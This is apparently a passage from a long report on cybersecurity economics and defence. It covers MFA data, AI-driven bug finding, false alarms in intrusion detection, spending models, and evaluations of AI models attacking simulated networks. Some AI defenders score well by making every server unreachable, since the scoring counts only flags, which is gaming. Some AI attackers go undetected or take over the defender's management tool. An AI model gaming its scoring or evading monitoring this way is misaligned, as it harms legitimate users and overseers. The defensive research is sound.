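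Attackers can also exploit many flaws that have nothing to do with memory safety. In VulnCheck's records for the first half of 2026, a third of the exploited flaws were in content management systems, the software behind many websites. Developers write much of that software in PHP, which already manages memory for them. Attackers look for missing permission checks and for ways to insert commands into a form, and Rust would not prevent either kind of flaw.

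### A second proof of identity

Multi-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity besides the password, often a code on a phone. Meyer, Burt and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, studied business accounts at the company in *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). Specialists reviewed a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022 and counted those that attackers had really taken over. The researchers then estimated the totals for all accounts with a method that epidemiologists use for conditions people underreport. By their estimate, attackers had taken over 1.0071 per cent of accounts without the second factor and 0.0079 per cent of accounts with it, a reduction of 99.22 per cent.

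Organisations that turn on a second factor may also be more careful in other ways, which could explain some of that difference. The same researchers partly avoided this problem by looking at 7,861 accounts that had a second factor and whose passwords attackers had already obtained and tried to use. The second factor stopped 98.6 per cent of these attacks. Codes sent by text message failed in 1.66 per cent of cases, compared with just under 1 per cent for codes and approval requests in Microsoft's own app.

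These averages hide large differences between attackers. Google's 2019 study of consumer accounts, which Meyer and colleagues cite, found that extra login checks stopped all automated attacks, 96 per cent of mass phishing and 76 per cent of targeted attacks. A targeted attacker can set up a copy of the login page and relay the victim's code to the real site within seconds.

Hardware security keys and passkeys block this method. The key signs a message that includes the address of the site the browser is actually visiting, so a signature made on the copied page does not work on the real one. Meyer and colleagues give no failure rate for such keys. The protection holds only if every way into the account requires the key, and an attacker can often go through account recovery instead. *We've Disabled MFA for You* (2023) tested ways past the second factor on 71 websites. On many of them, access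 to the associated email address was enough to switch it off. An attacker can also wait until the user has logged in and steal the cookie, the small file the site uses to recognise the browser. Anderson had already noted this weakness in Passport, Microsoft's early system for logging in to many sites with one account.

### Ninety-nine attempts in a hundred

Prevention can do more than buy time, although people often conclude otherwise because none of these controls is perfect. Suppose 100 attackers each try once, each success costs the company $100,000, and a control stops 99 of them. The loss falls from $10 million to $100,000. None of this benefit comes from buying time, because the control does not delay the one attacker who succeeds.

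The argument has two weak points. The first is that attackers can try again. If each attempt has an independent 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of getting in. Such a control is only friction to someone who loses nothing by trying again, and getting past it takes 100 attempts on average. But if the control fails only against the one attacker in a hundred who knows a way round it, the other 99 will not get in however often they try. The accounts with leaked passwords suggest that second factors are closer to this case, because the attackers already had the password and nearly all the attacks in the 30 days studied still failed.

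The other weak point is that the attacker who gets through may be the most dangerous. If 99 attempts would each have cost $10,000 and the hundredth would cost $10 million, stopping the 99 saves only 9 per cent of the total. Google's lower figure for targeted attacks gives some reason to worry about this. A company that mostly faces opportunists can expect prevention to remove most of its losses, but one that intelligence agencies often target cannot, and needs detection much more.

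### AI-assisted bug finding in 2026

Anderson's attacker had the advantage because searching for bugs took so many hours. In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about a month they had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. In June Anthropic opened the programme to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

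Mozilla used an early version of the model on its Firefox browser and fixed 271 flaws in a single release, compared with 22 fixes from an older model two releases earlier. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that the number of defects is finite, that an elite human researcher could have found every flaw the model has found, and that cheap discovery therefore removes the attacker's long-term advantage. Some of the flaws AI tools find are very old. Help Net Security's *The exploit gap is closing, and your patch cycle wasn't built for this* (2026) mentions one from 1998 in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

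Anderson's own model gives Mozilla's argument some support. If both sides search a thousand times faster, after a year the defender will have found all but about 45 of the million bugs. If all the others have been fixed, the attacker will then find a new one about every 22 years, instead of one a year. But during that first year the attacker could find as many as 1,000, so security may worsen before it improves. The calculation also assumes that every bug is equally easy to find and that nobody writes new ones.

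Above all, it assumes that somebody fixes the flaws. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and counted 23,019 possible flaws, and the model rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from independent firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6 per cent were real. By 22 May the company had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, and 75 of them had a patch. Many of the reports were recent, so more patches were on the way, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

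Organisations that install patches have similar trouble. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws published in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for 2025. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to deal with what the model had found. Hendrix and Faler also list outages that week at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase, the US Federal Aviation Administration and others, which suggest that hurried patching is breaking systems.

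Attackers have sped up too, though less than one might expect from the number of new flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) reports that the group saw attackers exploit 141 flaws between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attacks on previously unknown flaws rose from 8 a month to 11. More than half of the overall increase came from flaws that were already public and usually had a patch. Prompt patching could have prevented many of those attacks.

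Google saw attackers use only one in 431 of the flaws published in 2026. VulnCheck, which keeps its own list, found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, about the same rate as for other flaws. Its researcher Patrick Garrity thinks AI models have so far helped defenders more than attackers. He may be right, but only 126 of Anthropic's findings had been published by then, and an attacker who finds a flaw with AI has no reason to announce it.

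Whether defenders can now fix flaws faster than attackers use them depends on who has to make the repair. Mozilla can probably stay ahead, because it owns its code and sends updates straight to its users. Companies using another Anthropic model on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Organisations that depend on other people's patches mostly can't stay ahead. Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026) reports that customers of the security-testing firm Synack took 38 days on average to fix a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before. But when an AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software in 2026, six groups of attackers were exploiting it within a week of publication. Of the 100,000 flaws, defenders only have to fix in time the few hundred that attackers will use, but they can't be sure in advance which ones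 those are.

The Cloud Security Alliance therefore advises against relying on a race to patch and puts more weight on stronger boundaries between systems. Bala Paranj's *Seven Sections of 'React Faster.' Zero Sections of 'Prevent.'*, a developer's polemic against Anthropic's security advice, argues that scanning code is not prevention, since a flaw has to exist before anyone can find it. That definition is too strict, because Mozilla prevents an attack when it removes a flaw before an attacker finds it. But Paranj is right that scanning has to continue as long as people keep writing the same kinds of flaw. Mozilla warns that if AI writes more of the code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and new bugs could then appear faster than anyone finds the old ones.

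## The limits of detection and how to divide the spending

When a patch comes too late, defenders have to notice the attack. This is hard even with a very accurate detector, because attacks are a tiny fraction of the events a network records.

### Eighteen alarms in a thousand

Suppose a company's computers record a million events a day, such as logins and file transfers, and 20 of them are malicious. A detector flags 90 per cent of the malicious events and 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. It raises 18 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones, so an analyst who opens an alarm has a 1.8 per cent chance of finding an attack.

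Most people would guess a much higher figure because they think about how accurate the detector is and forget how rare attacks are, a mistake psychologists call the base-rate fallacy. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson applied the idea to computer networks, using an imaginary site with two intrusions a day that each left ten traces among a million records. He concluded that a detector's ability to suppress false alarms limits its performance much more than its ability to recognise attacks does. At this site, catching all 20 malicious events would raise the share of true alarms only from 1.8 to 2.0 per cent, while cutting false alarms to a tenth would raise it to 15 per cent.

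Axelsson wanted no more than one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events. A detector that met this standard but caught only 70 per cent of malicious events would raise 14 true alarms and 10 false ones a day. Most companies would be better off with it than with the detector that catches 90 per cent, because somebody could read all 24 alarms. The lower catch rate also matters less than it seems, because if the 20 malicious events belong to two intrusions, the analyst needs to recognise only one alarm from each.

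The detectors of the 1990s mostly fell short. In the tests Axelsson reviewed, several raised false alarms between ten and a thousand times too often. Programs that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. Some that looked for known patterns of attack came close to his standard, but in a trial for DARPA such programs were much worse at catching attacks that were new to them. These results are too old to be good evidence about current products, but the arithmetic still applies. Axelsson expected the problem of false alarms to get worse, because faster computers record more harmless events. If there were ten million events a day and the same 20 malicious ones, about one alarm in 560 from the detector that catches 90 per cent would be genuine.

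### Tired analysts and long queues

If an analyst needs five minutes for each alarm, 1,018 alarms take 85 hours, or nearly eleven eight-hour shifts. A team of four gets through 384 a day, so the queue grows by 634 a day. After five days, a new alarm will wait more than eight days to be read if the team takes them in order, and that wait adds to the detection time.

A team that far behind starts skimming, and people who see mostly false alarms get worse at judging them. Axelsson found no experiments on security staff, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that operators stop trusting a device that is wrong half the time. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) describes a later study, from 2012, that used simulated network alarms. Some participants trained on alarms that were 52 per cent real and others on alarms that were 12 per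 cent real. Both groups then judged a new set in which 32 per cent were real. Those who had trained on mostly false alarms missed more attacks and also raised more false alarms.

A more accurate detector would not remove all of this work. Analysts distinguish a false alarm, where nothing relevant happened, from a benign trigger, where a rule correctly spots something the organisation has decided to accept, such as an outdated version of Java. Yang, Chen and colleagues studied a working security operations centre (the team that watches the alarms), and the title of their paper, *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, adds real attacks that fail. Somebody has to rewrite the rules to keep benign triggers and failed attacks out of the queue. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules cause significantly more work if they do not separate failed attacks from successful ones, if they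 can repeat the same alert without limit, or if they are broad rules meant to catch more variants of an attack. Better-designed rules reduced the workload at one operations centre without reducing coverage.

Combining signals can help even more. Suppose the company raises an alarm only when two detectors, each as good as the one above, flag the same event. If their errors are independent, both flag about 16 of the 20 malicious events and only one harmless event in the million, so 94 per cent of alarms are real. But independence is hard to achieve. A large nightly backup, for example, may look like data theft to both detectors. If the second detector also flags one in ten of the harmless events that the first one flags, the company gets 100 false alarms a day, and only 14 per cent of its alarms are real. The company therefore gains more by pairing different kinds of evidence, such as an odd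 login and an odd file transfer, than by buying another product that monitors the same thing.

Roelofs et al. (2024) combined weak alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. Their model found all 592 attacks in the data and raised only 2 false alarms. The result is strong, but it comes from one company, and a method that combines existing alerts cannot find an attack that set off none of them.

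### How much to spend

Economists have tried to work out how much protection is worth buying. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, consider a firm with one set of data to protect. An attack on it succeeds with probability v if the firm spends nothing extra, and with the lower probability S(z, v) if it spends z. L is the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the chance that anyone attacks. The firm's expected net benefit is then

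[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

and it should keep spending until another dollar reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar makes a breach less likely, but by less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum makes the data perfectly safe. The firm cannot affect how often people attack, and the loss must not be catastrophic.

In one version of the model, spending z reduces the probability of a breach from v to S = v / (αz + 1), where α measures how productive the spending is. If α = 0.00001, v = 0.5 and a breach would cost the firm L = $400,000, its expected loss without any spending is $200,000. It does best by spending $41,421, about a fifth of that expected loss, which leaves it $17,157 better off. Spending twice as much makes breaches even less likely but reduces the net gain to about $7,800.

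For the two families of functions that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best spending is never more than 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss. In one family, the firm should also spend nothing on its most vulnerable data. With the same α and L, this applies when v is above about 0.7, because protecting such data costs more than it saves. Their example is the news that a firm is selling a division, which the firm can't contain because too many people already know it.

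The 37 per cent ceiling does not hold in general. Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* constructs functions that meet all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions and justify spending up to half the expected loss. Dropping one technical condition, the continuity of a second derivative, lets the figure approach 100 per cent. Willemson started from functions in which a finite sum removes the threat completely, as a hard barrier would. These break the ceiling because a firm that expects to lose $200,000 should be willing to pay $199,000 for a control that is certain to prevent the loss. Gordon and Loeb had excluded such controls by assumption.

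Gordon and Loeb also left out attackers who respond to the defence. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) includes such attackers and finds that the defender should generally spend substantially more than Gordon and Loeb recommend.

A firm can't use any of this to decide how to divide its money. In Gordon and Loeb's model, spending reduces the chance of a breach but not its cost. The model therefore leaves out backups and fast response, which make a breach less costly, unless the firm counts as breaches only the intrusions it fails to catch in time.

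### Letting the attacker find the weak point

A firm may also not know which weakness to fix. When British banks introduced chip and PIN cards, they correctly expected less fraud in shops, but they did not foresee how quickly criminals would move to foreign cash machines and to purchases where nobody sees the card. Many of the banks later gave customers PIN readers for online payments.

Böhme and Moore (2010) modelled this pattern as the "iterated weakest link". A defender faces 25 possible attacks and can buy a defence against each. The defender can only estimate what each attack would cost the attacker, and σ measures how uncertain these estimates are. The attacker knows the true costs and in each round uses the cheapest attack still open, if it is profitable. The estimated costs start at $15,000 and rise in steps of $1,000. Each successful attack costs the defender $25,000 of an asset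 worth $1 million.

A defender who can buy more defences after each round can wait and see which attack comes, while a defender with only one chance to buy has to guess. In the table, the return is the net gain as a percentage of security spending.

| Uncertainty (σ) | Defences bought, one chance | Return | Defences bought at the start, repeated chances | Rounds with an attack | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
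| 0 | 11 | 51.5% | 11 | 0% | 51.5% |
| 1 | 12 | 31.2% | 9 | 6.1% | 52.8% |
| 4 | 0 | none | 7 | 15.7% | 35.2% |
| 8 | 0 | none | 3 | 32.7% | 18.9% |

When there is no uncertainty, the defender who can wait and the defender who has only one chance to buy defences both block the eleven cheapest attacks, and nobody attacks. When there is a little uncertainty, the defender who can wait buys fewer defences and suffers more attacks, but still gets a better return because less of the money goes on blocking attacks that would never have come. When there is a lot of uncertainty, the defender who has only one chance buys nothing.

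Waiting is rational here because each attack costs a fortieth of the asset's value, and the defender sees every attack and can close the gap before the next round. A good return on security spending would do little to make up for a hospital losing its patient records in the first round. Böhme and Moore count only the defender's own losses, and say that governments may need to step in where customers or other firms bear part of the cost. When their model includes up-front costs that the defender cannot recover, buying more protection at the start is the better choice, at least when uncertainty is moderate.

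### A defender who learns from attacks

In *A Learning-Based Approach to Reactive Security*, Barth, Rubinstein and colleagues (2009) imagine a defender who doesn't know about any weak point until someone attacks it. They draw the network as points joined by edges, where each edge is a step an intruder can take, such as from the web server to the database. The defender divides a fixed budget among the edges, and the more money an edge gets, the more an attacker has to pay to use it. After every attack, the defender learns which edges the attacker used and moves some of the budget to them.

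The result depends on how much of the budget the defender moves after each attack. Suppose two routes lead to equally valuable data. If the defender always puts the whole budget on the route attacked last, an attacker who alternates between them always finds an unguarded route and pays nothing. The defender in Barth and colleagues' model instead keeps a running weight for each edge, multiplies it whenever an attacker uses the edge, and divides the budget in proportion to the weights. Against the alternating attacker, the two weights stay nearly equal, and each attack costs the attacker about half the budget. No fixed division of the budget would do better on average. If the attacker settles on one route, its weight soon outgrows the other and nearly all the budget moves there, so the attacker can't keep exploiting a weak edge without causing the defender to strengthen it.

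They prove that the attacker's average profit approaches what it would have been against the best fixed defence, even one designed with complete knowledge of the system. When all edges are equally hard to defend, the gap after T attacks is at most

B × [√(ln E / 2T) + (ln E + 1) / T]

where B is the budget and E the number of edges. With ten edges, this is 14 per cent of the budget after 100 attacks and 4 per cent after 1,000.

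The learning defender can also beat a planner who has guessed wrong. If an attacker wants only one of ten identical-looking servers, a planner who doesn't know which one will probably spread the budget evenly, so only a tenth of it protects the target. The learning defender finds the target by seeing where the attacks go.

Barth and colleagues say this fails when an attack is catastrophic, because there is no next round in which to use the lesson, and when the budget is tied up in equipment and long contracts, because it cannot be moved as the attacks change. A defender also learns nothing from attacks that nobody notices, so a team with an eight-day queue of alarms would learn late, if at all. The guarantee also applies to an average over many attacks, and a company that suffers two serious intrusions a year would need fifty years to reach a hundred.

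Spending in this model makes an edge more expensive to use but never removes it, a deliberate choice by Barth and colleagues, who had a manager's budget in mind rather than single patches. Their theorem therefore does not show whether such friction is better than a hard barrier. Nor does it support buying time in the usual sense, because neither the learning defender nor the one who waits in the weakest-link game catches an intruder partway through an attack. Both suffer the attack and then strengthen prevention before the next one, much as Lockheed Martin's analysts did between December and June.

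### Dividing the money

A company's expected loss from intrusions depends on both prevention and detection. Suppose it faces ten attempts a year and each has a 10 per cent chance of getting in, so it expects one intrusion a year. An intrusion costs $5 million if the company misses it and $0.2 million if the company catches it in time, which it does half the time. The expected loss is 0.5 × $5 million + 0.5 × $0.2 million, or $2.6 million a year.

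Halving the chance of entry reduces this to $1.3 million. Raising timely detection from 50 to 75 per cent reduces it to $1.4 million, and doing both reduces it to $0.7 million.

The two improvements save $1.3 million and $1.2 million separately, but only $1.9 million together. When fewer intruders get in, better detection has fewer to catch, so its value falls from $1.2 million to $0.6 million. The company therefore has to consider the defences it already has and the price of each improvement. If the extra detection came from the noisy detector, with its thousand false alarms a day, reading those alarms would take about 30,000 hours a year. At $60 an hour, that would cost $1.8 million, more than the better detection saves.

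So the company could spend its next dollar on either prevention or detection, but the claim that defences mainly buy time is about their whole benefit. With no defences, ten intrusions a year would cost $50 million. Blocking nine of them saves $45 million, and catching half of what remains saves another $2.4 million. If we count detection first, it saves $24 million and prevention saves another $23.4 million. Prevention saves far more than detection when counted first and about the same when counted second, so this company's defences do not mainly buy time.

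It is right for a company whose attackers get in nine times out of ten. For that company, prevention saves at most $5 million and detection at least $21.6 million, whichever is counted first. Most of the benefit of friction should be counted under detection, because an intruder who has to work slowly is easier to catch in time.

### Forecasts from Gartner

Few companies could fill in those numbers with any confidence. Market analysts advise on the split anyway, and their advice has changed direction. Gartner (2016), a large research and advisory firm, told companies that they could not achieve perfect protection and predicted that they would spend 60 per cent of their security budgets on rapid detection and response by 2020. FF News gave the starting share as less than 30 per cent. Two months later Gartner (2016) noted that many practitioners still preferred to buy preventive measures. Gartner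 (2017) nevertheless called detection and response the top security priority of the year, and Gartner (2018) repeated the 60 per cent forecast.

The forecast is hard to verify because Gartner (2024) divides security spending into software, services and network security, and a single software product may both block attacks and report them.

In its newer forecast, Gartner (2025) predicts that what it calls preemptive security will take 50 per cent of IT security spending by 2030, up from less than 5 per cent in 2024. It also expects preemptive security to replace standalone detection and response as the preferred approach.

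Both forecasts are opinions about what companies will buy, not evidence about what works. Vendors also use such opinions to sell products. For example, the security company Rapid7 (2014) reported a Gartner analyst's call for faster detection and described its own product as the ideal answer.

The change of direction is also smaller than it sounds. Gartner's examples of preemptive security include threat prediction, deception and automated moving target defence. Deception means planting fake servers or passwords that honest staff have no reason to touch. It is mostly a form of detection, and it largely avoids the base-rate problem because its alarms are very likely to be real. Moving target defence adds friction by continually changing details of a system, so that what an attacker has learned goes out of date. A company that follows the 2025 forecast may therefore buy much of what Gartner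 recommended in 2016.

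## Experiments that time human and AI attackers

Researchers have tried to measure how long defences delay attackers by letting people, and more recently AI models, attack networks under controlled conditions. Spending forecasts do not show this delay, and breach records seldom do. Most of the experiments recorded how far the attackers got. Few measured how much time a defence added, and the clearest measurements come from single runs.

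### Students, office computers and hired attackers

Jonsson and Olovsson (1997), in *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, analysed experiments at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Students with ordinary accounts on a Unix network tried to do things their accounts did not allow, and recorded the time they spent. Jonsson and Olovsson suggested that an attacker's effort passes through three phases. In the first, the attacker is learning how the system works and seldom breaches it. In the second, the attacker uses standard attacks that other people have already worked out, and often succeeds. In the third, those attacks have run out, and the attacker has to invent new ones and rarely succeeds.

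In the standard phase, the times between successful breaches fitted an exponential distribution, so a breach was no more likely after a long wait than after a short one. If the average time to a breach is m hours, the chance of one within t hours is 1 − e^(−t/m). A defender who needs an hour to detect and respond would therefore be too late for 22 per cent of breaches, even if the average is four hours.

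The phases also suggest that patching well-known holes removes the productive middle phase and leaves the attacker with the slow work of inventing new attacks. An AI model trained on published attacks probably needs a much shorter learning phase than the students did. The students had permission and accounts, and they risked nothing by failing, so the time they took is a poor guide to how long a criminal would take to break in from outside.

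Holm (2014), in *A Large-Scale Study of the Time Required to Compromise a Computer System*, examined every intrusion detected on more than 260,000 computers over almost three years. The exponential distribution fitted these data badly. A log-normal distribution, in which short gaps are common and a few are very long, fitted the times between intrusions better, and a Pareto distribution, which also has a long tail, fitted the time to the first intrusion better. The choice of distribution affects how many early breaches a defender should expect. If the average time is four hours, 22 per cent of breaches come within the first hour under an exponential distribution, compared with 43 per cent under a fairly spread-out log-normal distribution (σ = 1.5).

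Holm also found that intrusions came closer together on computers that had already suffered several, possibly because some users take more risks than others or because staff had not completely removed the earlier intruder. His figures do not measure protection time, though, because nobody may be attacking an office computer for most of the time between two intrusions. They also leave out undetected intrusions.

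*The Tularosa Study* (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a defence changes what skilled attackers do. More than 130 professional red teamers, who attack networks with the owner's permission, spent two days on a practice network. The researchers varied whether the network contained fake systems as decoys and whether they told participants that deception might be in use. This made four groups, including one with neither decoys nor a warning.

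*Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (2021), by Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, compared the groups' progress and found that decoys combined with a warning had the largest effect relative to the group with neither. A company may therefore gain by telling attackers that it uses decoys, which costs almost nothing. The comparison leaves out the alarm raised when someone touches a decoy, which is the main reason for having decoys. It also leaves out what a real intruder might do after the warning, such as choosing another company or coming back in a month.

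### Thirty-two steps with nobody watching

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, in 3 of its 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

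The 20 hours are how long the work would take a person. AISI plotted the models' progress against the amount of text they processed, up to 100 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt, rather than against time. The result therefore shows that a model can do about 20 hours of human work without help, but not how much time a defender would have to stop it.

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* explains that Mythos Preview had an early version and a much stronger one, which Anthropic released to its partners in April. The difference between 3 and 6 successes is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models would differ by at least that much in a quarter or more of such comparisons.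 But the newer version was also the first model to solve AISI's other network, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

In all of these attempts, the networks had no active defenders or defensive software, the models started with access to the network, and they weren't penalised for actions that would normally set off an alarm. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended company networks, but AISI couldn't say for sure whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. It planned tests with monitoring and live response, but as of 26 October 2026 no post title on its blog mentioned results from them.

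AISI did come closer in July, when it tested several models on a copy of its own research platform that had the same alarms as the real system but no real data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that a model with an ordinary researcher's access found a way to reach other users' data. The attack needed five steps, and AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Finding it cost less than £150 in tokens.

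One basic commercial alarm system detected none of the models' activity. A more advanced one correctly flagged some of the aggressive behaviour, including repeated attempts to obtain credentials. Which alarm system a company buys can therefore matter more than how many steps an attacker must take. AISI does not report how soon the advanced system raised its alarms or whether anyone could have stopped the attack in time, so the test covers only part of the timing model.

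### Adding an AI defender

Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, compared attacks with and without a defender. They had Claude Opus 4.6 attack two large practice networks, one modelled on a company and the other on a health provider and a government agency in a military exercise. The defender was either the same model or alias2-mini, a smaller model from the security company Alias Robotics. Many of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, and others work for the firm that supplied the networks.

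| Network | AI defender | Length of attack | Machines taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | None | 4 h 11 min | 11 of 13 |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 12 h 9 min | 6 of 13 |
| Company | alias2-mini | 4 h 45 min | 11 of 13 |
| Military | None | About 48 h, over several sessions | 16 |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 6 h 53 min | 0 of 15 |
| Military | alias2-mini | 4 h 39 min | 0 of 15 |

On the company network, the Opus defender delayed the attacker by almost eight hours, mainly by changing passwords. But it did not change the factory passwords on the monitoring system, which had recorded the new passwords. The attacker read them there and took control of the network. The undefended attack had also relied entirely on default passwords, reused passwords and ordinary administration tools, and exploited no software flaw. Changing every default password would have been easy prevention, and it might have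 helped more than the eight-hour delay.

The alias2-mini defender detected the attacker after about 20 minutes, compared with about two hours for Opus. Early detection did not help, because the defender left all user passwords and the monitoring system's defaults unchanged. The attacker had every password on the network after less than two hours, and the defender locked itself out of its machine at hour four.

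Prevention seems to have worked completely on the military network. When the attacker reached the outer mail servers, the Opus defender noticed it within 32 minutes and blocked it 16 minutes later. The attacker spent another six hours looking for a way around the block but found none. The alias2-mini defender did much less, putting firewall rules on its own machine instead of on the network's firewalls and watching the wrong part of the network, but it lost nothing either. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues mostly credit the strong passwords and limits on login attempts already in place.

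But those measures had not kept the attacker out when there was no defender. The attacker took three machines in an undefended session of just over four hours and eight in another of more than 11 hours, and had compromised both organisations after about 48 hours in total. The most useful discovery was an administrator password that gave access to six machines at once. The defended sessions ended after about five and seven hours, so they show only that nobody got in during that time.

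Each defended result in the table also comes from a single run. The four hours for the undefended company network was the better of the attacker's two attempts. The other ended after some workstations crashed, with the attacker having taken six machines, the same number as in the run with the Opus defender. The threefold delay may be real, but one run on each side is too few to rule out luck. In every defended run, the defender also had a 30-minute head start, a full map of the network and the administrator passwords, while the attacker had to discover the network for itself.

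The same researchers tried different positions for the defender on two simpler networks, in one-hour sessions. With no defender on a six-machine network, the attacker took all six target files, or "flags", the first after 29 minutes. A defender on one of the two web servers delayed the first loss by 24 minutes, to 53 minutes, but the attacker used the equivalent route through the other server and took four flags. A defender controlling all six machines lost none within the hour.

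On a 30-machine network, defenders with control of every machine also lost no flags, and a single defender cost less than $3 to run. They kept the flags safe by making every server unreachable, which shut out legitimate users too. The score counted only flags, so defenders lost no points for this.

### Twenty attacks and a defence with two tiers

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic APTs*, ran 20 more attacks on the same two large networks. Opus 4.6 was again the attacker, with instructions to imitate one of five known state-sponsored groups, and each attack lasted about five and a half hours. All ten attacks on the company network succeeded. On the military network, every attack ended in a win for the defenders or a stalemate. In one of those runs the attacker took two machines, but only after the defender's session had ended.

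Balassone and colleagues conclude that network layout alone decided who won. The military network divides its machines into separate segments, while an intruder can move easily around the company network. That conclusion is too strong to draw from two networks that also differed in other ways. For example, the company network came with known passwords on important equipment. The win-or-lose result also leaves out how many machines the attacker took. On the company network, the attacker still beat the stronger defender, Opus, but took 4.6 machines on average, about half the 9.8 it took against alias2-mini.

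They also argue that longer sessions would have changed nothing, because the attackers on the military network had stopped trying new approaches and kept repeating the same scans. That may be right when a defender is blocking them, but the same model had eventually got through the same network when no defender was present. So it remains unclear whether the network's segments would have kept stopping the attackers or only delayed them, if the sessions had lasted two days.

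Detection took from 8 minutes to more than two hours, and three attackers were never detected. Defenders mostly noticed attackers through network scans or many failed logins. These figures probably make detection look easier than it is, since none of the attackers used the usual methods of hiding, even when imitating groups known for stealth. On the company network, attackers in eight of the ten runs took over the defender's tool for managing machines, which let them control those machines without looking unusual.

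In *BlueSTAR*, Boboila, Cadet and colleagues (2026) tested a defender with two tiers. Fixed rules respond immediately to known signs of attack, while a language model looks for connections between weaker signs over time. The researchers ran seven kinds of attack on two practice networks. They scored the defender on how far the attacker got, how much important systems were harmed and how much disruption the defence itself caused, so unplugging the network would count against the defender.

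When an attacker kept returning with a stolen credential, the rules alone ended each session but did not stop the attacker from starting another. The language model detected that this response was failing and blocked the credential. In another attack, where the signs were too noisy for fixed rules, the rules alone lost all five protected targets, while the rules and language model together lost none.

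This kind of defence checks the network in cycles, so it can't detect that a response has failed until at least one cycle later. The language model also can't keep up with raw logs. The best model Boboila and colleagues tried on them was 3.7 times too slow, only 3.8 per cent of its alarms were correct, and it would have cost $37 million a year. Filtering the logs first cut the cost to about $2,000. The base-rate problem that Axelsson described therefore affects AI defenders too, and ordinary software has to do much of the sorting before they can help. The tests also excluded attackers who study the defender and adapt, which Boboila and colleagues call an open problem.

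### Impossible or only tedious

Security advisers disagree about how much delay helps against attackers like these. Anthropic's *Preparing your security program for AI-accelerated offense* (2026) separates controls that make an attack impossible from those that only make it tedious, such as extra machines to pass through, rate limits, services on unusual ports and login codes sent by text message. Anthropic expects the tedious kind to be much less effective against an attacker that can grind through the steps. It prefers credentials tied to a piece of hardware, tokens that expire, and "network paths that do not exist rather than paths that are merely inconvenient". It treats network segments as only a backstop. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), which announces a guide for companies that use such agents, similarly warns of attacks "designed to succeed through persistence rather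 than exploitation".

In *Preparing Your Networks for the "AI Storm"* (2026), the Cloud Security Alliance says that boundaries inside a network will "slow down attacks and buy us the time to update deployments". It wants several layers, so that an attacker has to get past all of them. For industrial systems that an owner cannot disconnect from the internet, it suggests two or more firewalls from different makers, so that one unknown flaw does not let an attacker through all of them.

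Neither organisation gives measurements to support its position. Anthropic says it ranked its advice by which controls it had seen hold and which weaken, but it does not publish those observations. It also sells the kind of AI model it recommends for scanning code and sorting alarms. Cisco, which sells network equipment, sponsored the Alliance's paper, and the paper tells readers to replace old network equipment.

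In practice they recommend many of the same things, including zero trust. They differ mainly over what a boundary inside a network does, and the answer depends on the boundary. A rule that blocks all traffic between two segments is a hard barrier, while one that allows some traffic leaves a route an intruder may be able to use.

Anthropic's test also conflates an attacker's patience with speed. A rate limit slows a fast attacker but doesn't stop a patient one. If one account can copy only 1,000 records an hour, copying a million takes nearly six weeks, however fast the attacker's software is. A patient attacker can wait, or steal 50 accounts and finish in 20 hours, but the defender has that time to notice. Expiring tokens work against attackers who wait. A stolen token that lasts an hour is useless the next day, though the expiry doesn't stop an attacker who finishes in 30 minutes. AI makes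 attackers both faster and more persistent, so defenders need both kinds of control.

Some controls that look merely tedious to get past are effectively impossible to defeat by persistence. On the military network, one attacker made more than 80,000 password guesses without success. If a password is long and random, another 80,000 guesses barely improve the chance of finding it.

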